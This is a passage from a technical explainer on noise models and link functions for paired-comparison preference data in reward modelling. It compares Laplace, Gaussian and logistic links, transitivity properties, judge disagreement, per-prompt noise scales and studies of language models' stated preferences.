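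Independent Laplace noise is a popular alternative for the same task, but it is harder to analyse. The simple formula above covers only pairs, and *Permute-and-Flip* (2020) reports that no simple closed form is known for the selection probabilities in general, because they involve a complicated integral. The same paper compares the methods on three options, two of them tied below the best, and finds that the coin procedure has a lower expected error than Laplace noise at every gap. Exponential noise also does better on pairs. For the same b and a gap of b, it picks the better option 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Laplace noise.

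### Dawkins's threshold model

Makur and Singh credit the Laplace model to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who published a threshold model of choice in *Animal Behaviour* in 1969. In Dawkins's model, each option has a fixed threshold, lower for more attractive options, and the animal's level of excitation varies at random, rather than the rewards. If the excitation exceeds only one threshold, the animal chooses that option. If it exceeds both, the animal picks either one with equal probability, and if it exceeds neither, the animal waits for a new level.

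Let q_A be the chance that the excitation exceeds A's threshold, and define q_B and q_C likewise. If A is more attractive than B, the animal chooses B only when the excitation passes both thresholds and the random pick goes to B. Among the occasions on which the animal makes a choice, this has probability

½ q_B/q_A.

Setting each latent reward to r = b·ln q turns the expression into ½exp(−Δ/b), so the preference probabilities follow the Laplace link. They do not otherwise depend on the distribution of the excitation, and that distribution cannot be inferred from choices.

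Suppose q is 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. The animal prefers A to B in 75% of choices and B to C in 75%. The upset rate for A against C is ½ × 0.2/0.8 = 12.5%, so the animal prefers A in 87.5% of choices. In general, the upset rate over two steps is twice the product of the rates for each step. Given the same two 75% rates, Bradley-Terry would predict 90% for A over C, and the independent-Laplace link 89.2%.

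Yellott proved that a model with independent, identically distributed noise matches Dawkins's threshold model for pairs only if the noise difference is Laplace. For three options, no such noise matches it. In the threshold model, the animal picks C in a third of the cases where the excitation passes all three thresholds, or ⅓ × 0.2/0.8 = 8.3% of its choices. This figure stays the same wherever B lies between A and C. With noisy rewards, C must be chosen less often as B improves, because B's reward exceeds C's more often. Yellott considered the threshold model's prediction too strong to hold generally. The threshold, Bradley-Terry and Gaussian models all fitted Dawkins's pairwise data very well, so those data did not help to decide between them.

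### Answers with different scales

Some answers are harder to judge than others, so their noise may have different scales, b_A and b_B. The Fourier transform of a Laplace density is 1/(1 + b²t²), and for independent variables the transforms multiply. Partial fractions split the product into two Laplace terms:

1/((1 + b_A²t²)(1 + b_B²t²)) = [b_A²/(1 + b_A²t²) − b_B²/(1 + b_B²t²)] / (b_A² − b_B²).

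Each term on the right has a known tail, so for Δ ≥ 0 the upset probability is

[b_A² exp(−Δ/b_A) − b_B² exp(−Δ/b_B)] / [2(b_A² − b_B²)].

With scales of 1 and 2 and a gap of 1, the probability of an upset is 0.343, so the judge prefers A with probability 0.657. Swapping the scales leaves these probabilities unchanged, so it does not matter whether the better or the worse answer is harder to judge. At large gaps, the term with the larger scale dominates, and nearly all upsets come from the noisier answer.

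If the scales are equal, the formula gives 0/0, but its limit is the independent-Laplace link. A program should switch to that link when the scales are nearly equal, to avoid rounding errors. As b_B shrinks to zero, the formula approaches the Laplace link with scale b_A, so the Laplace link also suits a judge who compares a new answer with a reference answer whose quality is known exactly.

For a given gap, the probability in the Gaussian model depends only on the spread s, but in the Laplace model it also depends on how the noise is divided between the two answers. For s = 2 and a gap of 1, the probability is 0.724 if both answers are equally noisy and 0.753 if all the noise is on one of them.

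One-sided errors with unequal scales behave less tamely. Alptekinoglu and Semple (2018), in *Heteroscedastic Exponomial Choice*, extend their model to options with different variances and keep the closed-form probabilities. For two answers, let the judge subtract exponential errors with means b_A and b_B, and let Δ be the gap before these deductions. B wins if A's deduction exceeds Δ and the excess is larger than B's deduction, so for Δ ≥ 0 its probability is

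exp(−Δ/b_A) · b_A/(b_A + b_B).

With skewed noise, a judge can prefer one answer most of the time even though it makes no better an impression on average. Suppose the average deduction is 2 for A and 1 for B, and A starts 1 ahead. The two answers then make equally good impressions on average, but the judge prefers A 60% of the time. This happens because A usually loses little and occasionally loses a lot, and each label records only which answer was preferred, not by how much. Independent symmetric noise would give a 50–50 split.

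### Correlated Laplace noise

A covariance matrix Σ completely describes Gaussian noise with mean zero, but not Laplace noise. The usual extension, the symmetric multivariate Laplace distribution, multiplies Gaussian noise of covariance Σ by √W, where W is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Each comparison has a new draw of W, which applies to all its noise terms. The covariance matrix is still Σ because W has mean 1.

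Once W is fixed, the noise difference is Gaussian with variance Ws², where s² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B as before. Its Fourier transform is exp(−Ws²t²/2), and averaging this over W gives 1/(1 + s²t²/2). That is the transform of a Laplace distribution with scale s/√2, so

P(A preferred to B) = 1 − ½exp(−√2Δ/s) for Δ ≥ 0.

With standard deviations of 1 and a gap of 1, the probability rises from 0.779 at a correlation of −0.5 to 0.816 at zero and 0.878 at 0.5. As in the Gaussian model, pairwise labels depend on Σ only through the spreads, so the same ambiguities remain.

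We can picture W as the judge's carelessness during a comparison. W is below about 0.1 in 10% of comparisons, when the judge is very precise, and above 2.3 in another 10%. Carelessness multiplies both errors, so it does not cancel in the comparison, whereas a passing mood that adds the same amount to each error does.

Because the two answers share W, their noise terms are dependent even when they are uncorrelated. A large error on A suggests a careless comparison, and therefore a larger error on B. With standard deviations of 1 and no correlation, the probability at a gap of 1 is 0.816. If each answer has its own independent W, the noise terms are independent Laplace variables with the same standard deviations, and the probability falls to 0.792. When the noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance, the choice between the two Laplace links therefore depends on whether carelessness affects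 both answers together or each separately.

Laplace noise can be correlated in other ways. If each answer has independent Laplace noise of scale b and a shared mood shifts both impressions, the total noise terms are correlated. The mood cancels in the comparison, however, so the independent-Laplace link still applies, whatever the mood's distribution. Specifying "Laplace noise with correlation 0.5" therefore does not determine the link. Yellott concludes that the noise distribution cannot be identified from choices without assuming independence.

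### Misleading names

"Double exponential" can mean either the Laplace or the Gumbel distribution, which give different link functions. Vojnovic and Yun use the term for the Gumbel and list the Laplace separately. Checking the formula before copying a result avoids confusing the two.

The Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty about a fitted model using a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting parameters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a "Laplace-based reward model" that uses this approximation. The model has a logistic link, and the approximation covers only the last layer's parameters, about 512 of them when the reward model is built on a language model.

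The graph Laplacian is a matrix that records which items judges have compared. In its simplest form, each item's diagonal entry is the number of other items it has been compared with, and the entry for two compared items is −1. Makur and Singh use it to measure estimation error for any link function that meets their conditions. "Laplacian noise", by contrast, usually means noise with a Laplace distribution.

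## How the preference probabilities differ between families

When the reward gap and the scale parameter are both 1, the judge prefers the better answer with probability 0.841 under the Gaussian link, 0.816 under the Laplace, 0.731 under the logistic and 0.724 under the independent-Laplace. These probabilities differ mostly because the same scale parameter gives each formula a different amount of noise. The standard deviation is 1 in the Gaussian, 1.41 in the Laplace, 1.81 in the logistic and 2 in the independent-Laplace. Comparing the shapes of the curves requires a common scale, which can be chosen in more than one way.

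### Matching the scales

Matching by spread gives every noise difference the same standard deviation. When that standard deviation is 1, the Laplace link has b = 0.707, the independent-Laplace link has b = 0.5, and the logistic link is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/0.551)), where 0.551 is √3/π. Tsukida and Gupta (2011) use this match in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* to compare Bradley-Terry with Thurstone's Case V.

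Matching by slope instead makes the curves equally steep at Δ = 0. The slope there equals the density of the noise difference at zero. At a spread of 1, it is 0.399 for the Gaussian, 0.453 for the logistic, 0.500 for the independent-Laplace and 0.707 for the Laplace. Matching the Gaussian's slope requires increasing the spread to 1.14 for the logistic, 1.25 for the independent-Laplace and 1.77 for the Laplace.

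Matching the two families by spread is the natural choice when the analyst has measured the noise separately. Matching them by slope suits a dataset in which almost every pair is close, because those labels determine little beyond the steepness of the curve near zero. If the labels cover both easy and hard pairs, the best-fitting scale usually lies between the scales that these two methods give.

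The choice of scale also affects training code. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a logistic score difference with its scale fixed at 1, the usual convention for reward models. A programmer who replaces the logistic function with Φ and changes nothing else also reduces the assumed standard deviation from 1.81 to 1.

The same problem affects the coefficient β in DPO. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) writes the preference probability for a general noise family as F(βΔ), where Δ is now a difference of log-ratios between the trained model and the reference model. It shows that β = λ/s_a, where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model and s_a is the scale of the judge's noise. A β of 0.1 with the logistic link corresponds to 0.055 with the Gaussian link if the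 spreads match, or 0.063 if the slopes match. An experiment that swaps the link but leaves β at 0.1 therefore changes both the shape of the noise distribution and its scale.

### Four curves with the same spread

The table gives the probability that the judge prefers the better answer when every noise difference has a spread of 1.

| Reward gap Δ | Gaussian | Logistic | Independent-Laplace | Laplace |
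|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.712 | 0.724 | 0.753 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| 1.7 | 0.955 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.9957 | 0.9950 | 0.9928 |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 0.99929 | 0.99916 | 0.99825 |

A judge with a Laplace noise difference makes fewer mistakes than a Gaussian judge on close pairs and more on easy ones. The Laplace noise difference lies within half a standard deviation of zero in 51% of comparisons, against 38% for the Gaussian, so a small reward gap often outweighs it. Because the two distributions have the same variance, the Laplace's many small values are balanced by some very large ones, which cause mistakes at gaps where a Gaussian judge almost never errs.

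The Laplace curve also bends more sharply at small reward gaps. Under the Gaussian link, the first half-unit of reward gap adds 19 percentage points to the preference probability and the next half-unit adds 15. Under the Laplace link, these figures are 25 and 12. The Gaussian density is flat at its top, so its link is nearly straight for small gaps, while the Laplace density falls immediately on either side of its peak.

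All four curves almost meet at a gap of about 1.7, where the better answer wins between 95.5% and 95.6% of the time. If the spread were known to be 1, labels on pairs with that gap would look practically the same under every family.

Beyond that point the Gaussian upset probability falls much faster than the others. It falls roughly like exp(−Δ²/2), so each further unit of gap reduces it by a larger factor, 17 between gaps of 2 and 3 and 43 between 3 and 4. The Laplace upset probability falls by a factor of 4.1 each time. In 100,000 comparisons at a gap of 4, the expected number of upsets is 3 for the Gaussian, 71 for the logistic, 84 for the independent-Laplace and 175 for the Laplace. At that gap, a Laplace upset is about 55 times as likely as a Gaussian one.

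The logistic link is closer to the Laplace family here than its bell-shaped density might suggest, because its tail is exponential. For large gaps, its upset probability is almost exactly exp(−Δ/0.551). Excess kurtosis, a common measure of how much a distribution combines a sharp peak with heavy tails, is the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for the Gaussian, 1.2 for the logistic, 1.5 for the independent-Laplace difference and 3 for the Laplace. At equal spread, the logistic and independent-Laplace curves never differ by more than 1.2 percentage points, so Bradley-Terry would describe the labels rather well if each answer carried its own Laplace noise.

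When the curves are matched by slope, so that each is as steep at zero as the Gaussian, the probabilities at a gap of 1 are 0.841 for the Gaussian, 0.831 for the logistic, 0.818 for the independent-Laplace and 0.775 for the Laplace. The Gaussian link now gives the highest probability at every positive gap, and the curves no longer cross. At a gap of 4, an upset is about 650 times as likely under the Laplace link as under the Gaussian, compared with about 55 times at equal spread. Laplace judges are therefore better on close pairs only at equal spread. Under both matches, the Laplace curve climbs quickly near zero compared with how slowly it approaches certainty.

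Another way to compare the links is to choose each scale to minimize the largest difference from the Gaussian curve across all gaps. The logistic link then stays within 1 percentage point of the Gaussian, the independent-Laplace link within about 1.5, and the Laplace link within about 2.8. Tsukida and Gupta conclude that Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry produce very similar results, which is right for most preference rates.

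### From preference rates to reward gaps

Reading the curves backwards gives the following gaps, again for a spread of 1.

| Preference for the better answer | Gaussian | Logistic | Independent-Laplace | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.253 | 0.224 | 0.205 | 0.158 |
| 73% | 0.613 | 0.548 | 0.516 | 0.436 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.53 | 2.60 | 2.77 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 3.81 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

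The Gaussian gap is Φ⁻¹(p), the logistic gap is 0.551 ln(p/(1 − p)), and the Laplace gap is −0.707 ln(2(1 − p)) for p ≥ ½. The independent-Laplace link has no inverse in elementary functions, so its gap has to be computed numerically.

Tsukida and Gupta point out that Bradley-Terry gives slightly smaller gaps than Thurstone's model for rates near ½ and slightly larger ones for rates near 0 or 1. The Laplace link differs from Thurstone's model in the same way, but by more. The Laplace gap is 29% smaller than the Gaussian gap for the blue-sky answers, which split 73–27, and 42% larger for a pair that splits 99.9–0.1.

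Some of these differences depend on how the links are matched, but the ratio between two gaps under the same link does not. The gap that produces a 99% preference is 9.2 times the gap that produces a 60% preference under the Gaussian link, 11.3 times under the logistic, 12.7 times under the independent-Laplace and 17.5 times under the Laplace.

These ratios can determine whether a change to a chatbot counts as an improvement. Suppose judges prefer a new version's answers 99% of the time on one prompt, but prefer the old version's answers 60% of the time on twelve others. Under the Gaussian link, the gain is 2.33 and the losses total 3.04, so the average reward falls, as it does under the logistic link. Under the independent-Laplace link, the gain is 2.60 and the losses total 2.46, so the average rises, and it rises by more under the Laplace link. Reinforcement learning with these rewards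 would push the chatbot in opposite directions depending on the link, even though the preference rates are the same.

### Combining two comparisons

If the judge prefers A to B with probability p and B to C with probability q, how often should the judge prefer A to C? Every link gives an answer, and the answer does not depend on the scale. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, write the general rule as

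P(A preferred to C) = F(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q)).

The rule holds because the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. Doubling the scale doubles both gaps, but the link then divides their sum by twice as much, so the result is unchanged. The rule assumes that every pair has the same spread.

Under the Gaussian link, probits add, where the probit of p is Φ⁻¹(p). An 80% preference has a probit of 0.842. Two such steps add up to 1.683, which corresponds to a preference probability of Φ(1.683) = 0.954.

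Under the logistic link, where odds multiply, two preferences at 4 to 1 give 16 to 1, or 0.941.

The Laplace link has the same rule as Dawkins's threshold model. If p and q are both at least ½, C beats A with probability

2(1 − p)(1 − q).

Two upset rates of 20% give 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8%, so the judge prefers A to C with probability 0.920.

The independent-Laplace link has no comparably simple rule. An 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.466b, and doubling that gap raises the preference to 93.4%.

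| Each of the two steps | Gaussian | Logistic | Independent-Laplace | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| 60% | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.680 |
| 80% | 0.954 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.920 |
| 90% | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.980 |

When both steps are weak preferences, the families give almost the same probabilities. Every link is close to a straight line near zero, so the leads over 50% roughly add, and two steps of 55% combine to about 60%. The differences grow with stronger steps and longer chains. After four steps of 80%, the last answer should beat the first in about 4 of 10,000 comparisons under the Gaussian link, 39 under the logistic, 56 under the independent-Laplace and 128 under the Laplace.

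Yellott also relies on the combination rule to prove that two links allow the same pairwise probabilities only if one is a rescaled copy of the other. Suppose links F and G combine every p and q in the same way. Let h convert a gap under F into the gap under G that has the same preference probability. Because the combined probabilities agree, h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y) for all gaps x and y. The only continuous functions that satisfy this are h(x) = ax, so F(x) = G(ax), which makes F a rescaled copy of G.

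An analyst can learn the link from the data instead of choosing it from a short list of shapes. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) fits the link and the rewards together, with the link as a rising curve made of straight segments. It argues that the best of several candidate links may not be the best possible one. A learned curve also has a combination rule, but usually not one with a short formula.

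Developers often compare two chatbots through a common opponent. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time and C to B 80% of the time. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B minus the gap between C and B. Under the logistic link, A's odds against C are the ratio of their odds against B, 9/4, so the judge prefers A to C with probability 0.692. The Gaussian link gives Φ(1.282 − 0.842) = 0.670. Under the Laplace link, the probability that C beats A is half the ratio of B's win rates against A and C, ½ × 0.1/0.2 = 0.25, so the judge prefers A with probability 0.750. The independent-Laplace link gives 0.711.

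With a common opponent, the Laplace link gives the most decisive prediction and the Gaussian link the least, the reverse of their order in the 80% chain. Moving from 80% to 90% requires a larger increase in the gap under the Laplace link, so the same two records imply a larger difference between the items. The predictions also differ more, with 8 percentage points between the Gaussian and the Laplace compared with 3.4 in the chain.

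Differences between strong preferences are hard to measure, though, and here every family has a weakness. Xu and Kankanhalli imagine a dataset in which A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time. Two reward models learn the 2% exactly but miss the 99% by about one point in either direction, one arriving at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that A beats C is 99.5% for one reward model and 50.1% for the other. (The paper prints 0.96 where its own formula gives 0.995.)

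The same errors move the Gaussian prediction between 50.1% and 95.2%, and the Laplace prediction between 50.3% and 99.8%. The prediction's sensitivity to a small error in the preference for A over B is the slope of the link at the gap between A and C, divided by its slope at the gap between A and B. At the original 99% and 2%, the prediction shifts at a rate of 14 points per point of error under the Gaussian link, 22 under the logistic, 23 under the independent-Laplace and 25 under the Laplace. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that for any smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing link, this rate has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty. Every such link flattens at large gaps, so a tiny change in a probability near 1 corresponds to a large change in reward.

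## Noise that differs between answers, prompts and judges

The rules for combining two comparisons assume the same noise level for every pair of answers. But a rambling answer can be harder to judge than a short one, a vague prompt can leave judges unsure what to look for, and one judge may read more carefully than another. A model with a single noise level can only fit these differences by adjusting the rewards. Letting the noise level vary avoids this, but it is then unclear whether the fitted variance reflects a judge's mistakes, disagreement between judges, or a reward model's uncertainty.

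### What each kind of noise rules out

Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C, each at least half the time. If all pairs share one link, the judge must prefer A to C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, which are both zero or positive, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap means a higher rate. This property, called strong stochastic transitivity, holds for any link that rises with the gap, including the Gaussian, Laplace and logistic links.

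With a general Gaussian covariance matrix, only the smaller of the two rates is guaranteed, a property known as moderate stochastic transitivity. The proof generalises the earlier one for two 75% rates and again uses s_AC ≤ s_AB + s_BC. Let m be the smaller of Δ_AB/s_AB and Δ_BC/s_BC, which is zero or positive. Then

Δ_AC = Δ_AB + Δ_BC ≥ m·s_AB + m·s_BC,

m·(s_AB + s_BC) ≥ m·s_AC,

so Δ_AC/s_AC ≥ m, and P(A preferred to C) ≥ Φ(m).

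Φ(m) is the smaller of the two rates. The proof only requires Φ to be increasing, so it also covers the correlated Laplace model, in which both answers share the same noise level.

For example, let answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The standard deviation of the noise difference is 2.06 for both pairs that include A and 0.71 for B and C.

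| Pair | Reward gap | Spread | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.596 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.760 |
| A over C | 1 | 2.06 | 0.686 |

A has a higher reward than B and wins most of their comparisons, but the judge prefers A to C less often than B to C. No single link function allows this. Ranking A and B by their win rates against C would put B first.

Neither model allows a cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each more than half the time. The judge prefers one answer to another more than half the time only if its reward is higher, and three rewards cannot be ordered in a cycle. Independent Laplace noise with unequal scales also rules out cycles, because the difference between the two noise terms is still symmetric around zero.

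Pooled preferences can form a cycle when judges rank the answers differently. If a third of the judges rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but no set of rewards with symmetric noise can reproduce these rates.

### Disagreement between judges

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited labels, with all pairs compared equally often, ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. This ranking agrees with the average rewards if the noise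 is independent, has the same distribution for every answer, and meets a further mild condition.

With unequal noise, the two rankings can differ. If we add two more answers just like C to the example above, B's average win rate becomes 67.1% and A's becomes 66.4%, so Bradley-Terry ranks B above A. A Gaussian model with a separate variance for each answer can fit all the rates and put A first.

Distributional preference learning uses such a model. For each answer, a neural network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

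−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

for every label that prefers A to B. This is Thurstone's Case III, with a network supplying the rewards and standard deviations. A second version replaces the Gaussian with probabilities for a fixed set of evenly spaced reward values. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that the variance represents hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as labels accumulate.

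They tested the method on a public dataset in which annotators compared half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They did not tell the reward model which criterion applied to each pair. To measure the effect of this hidden context, they computed r², the variance of the means across answers divided by the sum of that variance and the average σ². In the Gaussian version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. Combining the criteria adds a known disagreement, so the drop is good evidence that the fitted variance can reveal disagreement.

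The remaining 11% of variance in the helpfulness data could come from differences in taste or from careless labelling, and the training loss treats both the same way. This figure also depends on the assumed distribution, since the version with fixed reward values gave an r² of 0.63 for the same labels. It is therefore safer to compare r² within one version than between versions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the variance to make reward models more cautious. The cautious score is the first percentile of an answer's distribution, which is μ − 2.33σ for a Gaussian. They collected pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. All the reward models below learned from the combined data.

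| Reward model | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed reward values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed reward values, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions with a fitted variance did worse than Bradley-Terry until the score also penalized variance. The penalty works because harmful answers to these prompts tend to be helpful by one criterion and bad by the other, which gives them a high variance.

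A Gaussian variance cannot represent every kind of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a university admissions chatbot that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are slightly annoyed by the information and lose 1, while the other 20% gain 20. The average gain is 3.2, but 80% of the labels go against mentioning the grant. Any Gaussian model that reproduces this rate must assign a lower average reward to mentioning the grant, because a Gaussian's mean is also its median. The paper proves that no method can always recover the order of the average rewards from comparisons alone.

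If the data show who made each label, every judge can have a separate spread, which can help to separate error from disagreement. Suppose that two judges have the same latent rewards, but one prefers A to B 84.1% of the time and the other does so 69.1% of the time. The gap between A and B equals 1 spread for the first judge and 0.5 for the second, so the second judge is twice as noisy. That ratio has to be the same for every pair. If the first judge prefers A to C 97.7% of the time, the second should do so 84.1% of the time. If the second judge instead prefers C more than half the time, the two disagree about the answers, because symmetric noise cannot push the rate for the better answer below 50%.

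Pooling the labels of judges who differ only in reliability is fairly harmless if the same mix of judges labels every pair. The pooled rate is still an increasing function of the gap, so strong transitivity still holds, although the link has heavier tails. If the judges' variances follow an exponential distribution, the average of their Gaussian links is exactly the Laplace link, by the same calculation as in the carelessness model.

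If careless judges are assigned to particular pairs, the preference rates may not fit any Gaussian model with one covariance matrix for all comparisons. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. A judge with a spread of 1 compares A with B and B with C, and prefers the better answer 84.1% of the time in each case. A judge with a spread of 4 compares A with C, and prefers A 69.1% of the time. A shared covariance matrix cannot produce an A-C rate below both of the others, because it limits the spread for A and C to the sum of the other two spreads, which is 2 here.

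### A language model as the judge

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) applied Case III to language models' choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. In most experiments, each language model answered every prompt ten times, and the outcomes appeared in both orders. The fitted model gives each outcome an independent Gaussian utility with its own mean and variance.

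The fit improved with the size of the language model, and cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The paper measures fit by how often the fitted utilities predict the majority choice on held-out pairs. This is a weak test of the variances, because the predicted majority depends only on which mean is higher. Fitting a variance for each outcome can improve the estimated means, but high accuracy does not show that the variances are right.

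In *Utility Engineering*, all the choices for one fit come from a single language model, so the variance cannot represent disagreement between people. Part of the variance comes from the position of the options. When offered a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled option A. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. *Utility Engineering* interprets the constant choice of A as a way to express indifference, and reports that averaging over both orders clearly improved held-out accuracy.

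Position effects can also create variance when choices are not random. Suppose the first option always gets a bonus of k and there is no other noise. Across both orders, the noise difference is k half the time and −k the other half, so its standard deviation is k. The preference rate is 50% for gaps smaller than k and 100% for larger ones. A Gaussian fit would smooth these steps into a curve and give a nonzero variance, although each answer is predictable once the order is known.

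Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea of a single utility scale in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven language models to compare every pair among 50 jokes, 50 US cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 people whom a driverless car might sacrifice. In nearly every combination of language model and task, the preference rates fell short of strong transitivity by more than sampling noise could explain under one common link. The shortfall remained when they held the prompt wording and option order fixed.

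Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity. This holds under their definition, which requires every item's noise to have the same distribution, but *Utility Engineering* allows a different variance for each outcome. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, one noisy answer produces a shortfall of 7.4 percentage points even though the rewards are consistent. With wording and order fixed, the typical shortfall beyond sampling noise in the study ranged from 0.02 to 9.2 points, averaged over triples. The test therefore provides evidence against a common noise level, but unequal variances could explain at least some of the result.

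Cycles would be harder to explain. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the seven, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If this cycle reflects its true majority choices, no Gaussian model fits it, whatever the variances. But 50 items form 19,600 triples, so a few cycles will appear by chance, and the measure of shortfall does not distinguish cycles from milder violations.

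As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own rewards and its own rate of choosing at random. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains for half-lives and the driverless car. They did not compare it with a Gaussian model that has a variance for each item, and they acknowledge that correlated noise can look like a mixture unless the analyst models the covariance.

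The mixture suggests that a large variance might conceal conflicting estimates. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two components, which together account for 41% of the weight, and 41st in the largest component. Denver is actually the 19th-largest US city. A Gaussian fit would merge these two confident, incompatible estimates into one uncertain estimate somewhere in the middle. Its variance would then reflect the language model's inconsistency about a fact.

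A model that fits stated choices well also may not predict behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits the same Gaussian model to 28 combinations of language model and subject area, with held-out accuracy above 85% in each. The experiment then ties outcomes with high or low fitted utility to success at a task, and judges compare the resulting work without knowing which outcome was at stake. The paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and behaviour.

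### A noise scale for each prompt

Some prompts are harder to judge than others, whichever answers they receive. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives each prompt a noise scale q and models the preference probability as the logistic function of Δ/q. All answers to a prompt share the same q, so strong transitivity still holds among them. As with any noise scale, preference rates alone cannot determine q.

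Dividing by q reduces a noisy prompt's influence on training when the reward gap is small, but increases it when the gap is large. A label's effect on the gap is proportional to the slope of the loss. Raising q from 1 to 2 halves this slope at a gap of zero, but more than triples it at a gap of 4, from 0.018 to 0.060. Training on a noisy prompt therefore starts with smaller updates but continues to widen the gap for longer, because a noisier judge needs a larger gap to produce the same preference rate.

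To separate q from the rewards, Khorasani and colleagues use annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer an answer. Each rating corresponds to a margin that the reward gap Δ should exceed. One version of the method trains on (Δ − margin)/q and the other on Δ/q − margin. With a gap of 1.5, a margin of 1 and q = 2, the first expression is 0.25 and the second is −0.25. The second is negative because that version measures the margin in units of noise, so the gap would have to exceed 2.

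They proved that known margins determine q in the first version only if no assignment of one number to each answer reproduces the margins as differences. For example, suppose three answers have margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Adding the scores for the first two pairs and subtracting the score for the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q, so the scores determine q. If the margin for A over C is 2 instead, the sum is zero for every q, because assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces all three margins.

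This result assumes that the scores are known. Real data contain only choices and strength ratings, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of answers. Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate q from features of the prompt. They split the prompts into five groups, train five preliminary models that each leave out a different group, and compare each model's reward gaps on the group it left out with the margins. A small network then learns a scale between ½ and 2 for each prompt.

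The fitted scale may reflect annotators' uncertainty, an unclear task, or errors by the preliminary models, and Khorasani and colleagues do not assume that it equals the judges' noise. They also show that differences in answer length alone can make the fitted scale vary between prompts. Their best version, which corrects for length and was trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 68.0% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on a set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on a set of 800. A reward model judged the comparisons, and ties counted as half a win. These gains come from the margins, the noise scale and the length correction together, so they do not show how much the noise scale contributes.

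### Reward models that output a distribution

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the Gaussian with probabilities that a language model assigns to each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn independently for B. The paper interprets a wide distribution both as uncertainty in the reward model and as disagreement among annotators.

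Pairwise labels are not enough to choose between these, or even to determine the width. Suppose that judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and B always has a rating of 5. A could have a rating of 6 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.9. Ratings of 9 and 1 with the same probabilities would fit equally well, but give a standard deviation of 3.7. Comparisons with other answers narrow the possibilities, as do the labels of good, normal and bad quality that the paper adds in a second training method.

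Rating distributions with unrestricted shapes also allow cyclic preferences. On a nine-point scale, let A's rating be 2, 4 or 9, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7, each with probability one third. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 5 of 9 cases, although all three have an average rating of 5. A reward model of this kind can therefore fit cyclic labels that would contradict any Gaussian model, but the average ratings used to rank answers would not show the cycle.

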